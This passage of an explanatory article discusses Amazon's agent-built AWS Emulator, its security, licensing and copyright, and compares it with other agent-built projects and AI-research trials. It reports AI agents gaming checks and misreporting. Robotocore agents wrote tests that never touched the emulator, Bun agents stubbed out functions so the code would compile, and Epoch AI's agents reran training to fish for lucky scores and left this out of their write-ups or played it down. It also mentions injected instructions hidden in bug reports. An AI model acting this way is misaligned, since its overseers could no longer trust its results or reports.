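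Amazon has also had to fix one of its own tools that runs on developers' machines. AWS's *CVE-2026-18953* (2026), an August bulletin, describes a flaw in a program that lets AI assistants use AWS Transform, a service for converting old code. Versions before 0.1.5 could write files outside the intended folder. Such flaws often arise when a program accepts a file name containing "../", which means "go up one folder", and follows it out of the permitted folder. A fidelity test would probably not include such a name. AWS Emulator avoids some of this danger because it keeps stored files in memory rather than on disk.

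Outside code is a further risk. AWS warns that agents may choose software packages with known security flaws or refer to packages that do not exist. An attacker who guesses an invented name can publish a harmful package under that name and wait for an agent to install it. AWS recommends scanning every change for unexpected or vulnerable packages and downloading packages only from an approved collection. Such scans work as well on agents' code as on people's, and they are probably more reliable than a human reviewer, who may not know that a package has a flaw.

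No security flaw in AWS Emulator itself appears to have become public by early December, but this is only slight reassurance because the program had been out for less than four weeks. Users have to weigh any flaw it may have against a benefit that patricet mentions. Tests on the emulator no longer need real AWS keys on developers' machines, so a thief has fewer to steal.

### Who answers for defects

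Agents cannot be held responsible for a defect, so responsibility stays with Amazon as the publisher and with the companies that choose to rely on the program. But Amazon released the code under CC0, a public-domain dedication that provides it "as-is", with no warranty that it is accurate or free of errors. Most open-source licences contain a similar disclaimer, including the MIT licence that Floci and MiniStack use. A company whose application fails after a false pass would therefore have little basis for a claim under CC0, whether people or agents wrote the code.

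The lack of human review matters more in practice than in the licence. When a customer reports a serious flaw in ordinary software, the company can ask the people who wrote and approved the code why it works as it does. The emulator's engineers would have to ask an agent or read the code themselves. For most bugs, the agents can probably find and fix the cause faster than a person could. During an attack, though, a team that doesn't know the code will find it harder to decide whether a fix is complete and whether to tell users to stop running the program.

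Outside contributions raise a similar difficulty. It is unclear whether Amazon accepts code from the public. If it did, the emulator would include code written by people, and an attacker could submit harmful code in the hope that it got past the gates. Amazon could instead accept only bug reports or new fidelity tests and leave the code to its agents. A test is fairly easy to judge by whether it passes on real AWS. A bug report could also be used in an attack, since it can contain hidden instructions for the agent that reads it. The gates would have to catch any harmful change that resulted.

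A company that does not want to depend on the gates can copy the code and have its own programmers review it. CC0 allows this without conditions. But it would then have to keep up with a program that changes many times a day, or stay on an old version with a lower score.

### Copyright and the public domain

CC0 also avoids the question of who owns code that AI agents write. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing prompts does not by itself give a person enough control over the result to be its author. If agents wrote all the emulator's code from general instructions, Amazon may own no copyright in most of it in the United States, though other countries may treat it differently.

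This would be a problem under the MIT licence, because a publisher can require others to keep its copyright notice only if it has a copyright. Under CC0, it hardly matters whether Amazon has one. If Amazon has rights in the code, CC0 waives them, or grants everyone a free and unconditional licence where the law does not allow a waiver. If Amazon has no rights, the code was free to use from the start. Amazon gives up little by choosing CC0 if it could not have enforced a stricter licence.

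CC0 states that it does not waive patents, so Amazon could in theory release the code and still hold a patent on a method the code uses. The Apache licence, also common for open-source software, includes permission to use the contributors' relevant patents. Fedora, a version of Linux, stopped accepting new code under CC0 in 2022 because CC0 lacks this permission. Amazon is unlikely to sue developers for using a tool it wants them to use, but a company that plans to sell a product based on the code has more reason to ask a lawyer.

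CC0 cannot give away other people's rights either, and a publisher who uses it disclaims responsibility for checking whether any apply. A coding model may have learned from earlier emulators and could reproduce part of one closely enough to infringe its copyright. Human reviewers would probably not recognise the copied lines unless they knew the original. A program that compares new code with published projects would be more likely to find them, but it is unclear whether Amazon's gates include one. If copied code were found, anyone who had reused it would have to follow its original licence or remove it.

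## Where else agents have built software this way

AWS Emulator is one of several large programs that AI agents wrote in 2026 by copying something that already worked. The projects differ in what the agents used as a specification, where the expected test results came from, how closely people directed the work, and what the agents produced.

### Two other emulators of AWS

In March, one person working with Claude built an AWS emulator called robotocore in four days. robotocore's *A digital twin of AWS, built in 96 hours* (2026) describes the work through its prompts and reports 77 prompt sessions and 658 commits. In the first prompt, the person asked for a wrapper that had every feature LocalStack offered and was built around Moto, an open-source Python library that already imitated about 195 AWS services. LocalStack's features were therefore the specification, and Moto supplied much of the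 code. On the second day, 109 of the 147 services robotocore offered ran on Moto.

The project's weak point was where its tests got their expected results. On the third night, agents wrote tests in an automatic loop for about three hours. For each service, the loop looked for operations that worked, then had an agent write tests for them. The account doesn't mention any check against real AWS, so the tests may have recorded the emulator's own mistakes as correct.

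Of the 7,083 tests the agents produced overnight, 6,811 (96%) never contacted the emulator. They made invalid requests and expected an error, but AWS's Python development kit checks requests before sending them and raised the error itself, so the tests would have passed with the emulator switched off. After a review found this later in the day, the project deleted those tests and added a gate that allows at most 5% of tests to skip the emulator.

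Amazon's main safeguard would not have caught these tests either. The development kit raises the same error whether the request is meant for the emulator or for AWS, so all 6,811 would have passed on the real cloud too. One way to expose them is to run every test against a server that does nothing and reject any test that passes.

The person directing robotocore gave agents broad instructions, such as "You're in charge", and had agents do most of the checking. Twenty reviewing agents found and fixed 80 bugs in one morning. Unlike Amazon's emulator, the finished program applies IAM policies and imitates several accounts, but without tests on AWS, it is hard to know how accurately it does either.

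Alchemy's method is much closer to Amazon's. Its agents correct its specification using tests on the live cloud, then require a local emulator to pass the same tests. Some tests create a resource, check it through AWS's own API, change it, then delete it and confirm that the deletion worked. Others deploy a function that uses the resource, for example to store a file or send a message.

Alchemy started its emulator from a copy of Floci, and its agents repair the copy wherever a test fails. In one test, a function had to deliver the start of its reply before it had finished running. Floci sent the whole reply only at the end, so the agents changed the copy to send it in parts. The easiest way for the agents to cheat would be to loosen a test to suit the emulator, and Alchemy forbids this.

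By August, the emulator covered 219 kinds of resource in about 39 AWS services and passed 396 tests. Alchemy doesn't say how many tests failed, so these figures don't give a fidelity score. Alchemy also doesn't send its repairs to Floci's maintainers, because its agents produce them faster than the maintainers could reasonably review them. Amazon gives a similar reason for not having people review its own emulator.

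### Rewriting a program in another language

Agents rewriting a program have an even better reference than agents building an emulator, because they can read the old program's code as well as run it. This year, two companies used agents to rewrite large programs in Rust, a language whose compiler catches many memory errors.

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved it from the language Zig to Rust after years of crashes and memory leaks. GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises the costs.

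| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 lines of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| People | One engineer | One engineer for about three weeks, with a team's support |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

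The AI cost about 21 cents per line of new code for Bun, 20 cents for Carlini's C compiler and 15 cents for GitHub. Lines of code are a crude measure and the figures exclude engineers' pay, but they are surprisingly close for such different programs.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both the old and new versions. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote each piece and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

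Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, they undid each other's work with commands that reset the shared code, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped within a few hours.

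Agents wrote Bun's new code, but before merging it, Sumner checked that the tests were really running. The same check would have saved a night's work on robotocore. Sumner, who knew Bun well, also read much of the new code alongside the old. Amazon says its emulator's code did not get this kind of human review.

The new version passed every test on all six combinations of operating system and processor, but Sumner later counted 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, a Zig check called "assert" always runs the code inside it, while the similar Rust check, "debug_assert", is left out of the version that users get. The agents put a necessary step inside a "debug_assert", so the step ran for developers but not for users. Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place, which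 cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. Engineer's Codex says that the hidden behavior of an old system is exactly what agents miss.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and so has an interest in presenting the rewrite as a success. But some outside evidence comes from Willison, who found the names of 563 Rust files inside an ordinary copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun.

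GitHub was more cautious. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team moved the runtime to Rust in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The old and new parts worked side by side, and GitHub kept releasing new versions during the migration. If something broke, the team could look first at the component it had just replaced. But if the pull requests contained all the new code, they would average more than 6,000 lines each, and people could hardly have read that much as carefully as a small change.

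Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, came closer to Amazon's rule against human coding. In February it rebuilt Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, to run well on Cloudflare's own network. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* quotes the company as saying "no [human] hands have been on the keyboard". According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, one engineer directed the work for about a week, the AI cost about $1,100, and the result covered 94% of the Next.js API. Cloudflare listed four conditions that made this possible, starting with a well-specified API to copy, and warned that if any one was missing, the method "doesn't work nearly as well."

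### Work with nothing to copy

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a task without a finished product to imitate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way to train a language model that had already learned the basics. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, no internet access and no help.

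Neither came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training. Over similar training times, it achieved only 15%, and Sol apparently got that by copying methods it already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents also made their results look better than they were. Training involves chance, so the same method scores slightly differently each time. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. If scores typically vary by one point either way, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points too high on average. Fable 5 noted during the work that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of the model. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its own out.

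Epoch AI then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several bad results. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original.

The papers in these trials are a kind of specification. An agent that has read one knows what to build, but can't use it to check whether one step of the new code gives the right result. Amazon's agents can make such checks against AWS thousands of times a day while building AWS Emulator. The failures in these trials suggest that a description of the goal isn't enough, even for a method that people have already shown to work.

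Kirgis and colleagues left their agents even more to decide. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other weaknesses, the agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were bad at abandoning failed approaches. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported a similar result from a benchmark of 25 research problems, where agents had 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success, and all five models fell short of the target.

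However, agents can also do well without a finished product to copy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that make a model less likely to deceive users, flatter them or misbehave in other known ways. The agents could score every attempt because public benchmarks measure these faults. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used.

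Epoch AI's agents also had scores to aim at, so a score alone doesn't explain the success either. Chen and colleagues' agents could test an idea with about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and they worked on faults that other researchers had already defined and studied. The people those agents beat had only a working day, whereas SDPO came from a finished research project.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

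The tasks differ in several ways at once. When an emulator fails a test, the agent can see which request went wrong and what the reply should have been, whereas a bad score for a training method doesn't show the agent what to change. Work on an emulator can also be divided into thousands of small repairs that many agents make at the same time, while a new training method may depend on one good idea. Finally, Amazon's agents know that a correct answer exists, because AWS has just returned it.

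The choice of model probably does not explain the difference. Sumner used an early version of Fable 5 for much of the work on Bun, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement for Epoch AI. But Bun had dozens of agents and an engineer who corrected them. An engineer watching Epoch AI's experiment could have told Fable 5 on the first day that lucky repeats wouldn't count.

The projects were also judged by different standards. Epoch AI's standard was to match the original, and Amazon's emulator would also have failed it. But the emulator was useful to some customers when it passed 56.5% of its tests, because they could use the parts that worked. A training method that brings 15% of a known method's benefit is of little use to anyone who can use the known method.

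Published results are biased toward success. A company whose agents fail to rewrite a program has little reason to write about it. Epoch AI published a poor result because it had set out to measure what agents could do. The successful rewrites show that the method can work, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

A controlled experiment could separate some of these causes. Amazon could have the same agents build one service twice with the same budget, once with access to live AWS and once with only the API model and the manual. It could then test the fidelity of both versions with tests the agents had not seen. The difference in scores would show how much access to live AWS contributes.

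### How long agents can work alone

Agents took shortcuts in successful and unsuccessful projects alike. Robotocore's agents wrote tests that tested nothing, Bun's emptied functions to make them compile, and Epoch AI's repeated runs until they got a better result by chance. The projects differed in how easily someone could find the shortcut and undo the damage. In Bun, any test that used an empty function would have failed. Epoch AI's researchers had to check the agents' work themselves, because the write-ups made it look better than it was.

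These cases suggest that agents can work for days without close supervision when a check is quick, comes from a source they cannot alter, and points to a problem small enough to fix. Live AWS and Bun's old tests met these conditions well. Robotocore's overnight tests did not, and agents produced thousands of worthless tests in three hours. A person still has to make sure the check measures the right thing, because agents can satisfy a bad check as quickly as a good one.

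Long runs don't prove that the work is useful. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents based on 18 models compete to train a model faster, in runs of up to eight days. The contest has an automatic score, so the agents always had something to improve. But the company is not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would be used in real training.

### What the emulator shows about automating AI research

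AI research includes a great deal of engineering, such as writing training code, preparing data and keeping experiments running. Owen and Bye note that agents can already do many software tasks of this kind, and can improve a result when someone has defined how to measure it. AWS Emulator adds evidence that hundreds of agents can sustain such engineering on one large program for months. A laboratory could use a similar arrangement to move its training software to a new type of processor, for instance, because the agents could check the new version's results against the old version's.

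The emulator is much weaker evidence that agents can choose a research question, invent a method or recognise an important result. Amazon's engineers decided what to build, and AWS had already settled how every service should behave. Agents that are good at engineering are not necessarily good at these research tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad at them.

Epoch AI's result also comes from older models, and newer ones may do better. Epoch AI can't repeat the same experiment with newer models, because the answer may be in their training data, so each new generation needs a discovery made after its training. Other tests can include the latest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.
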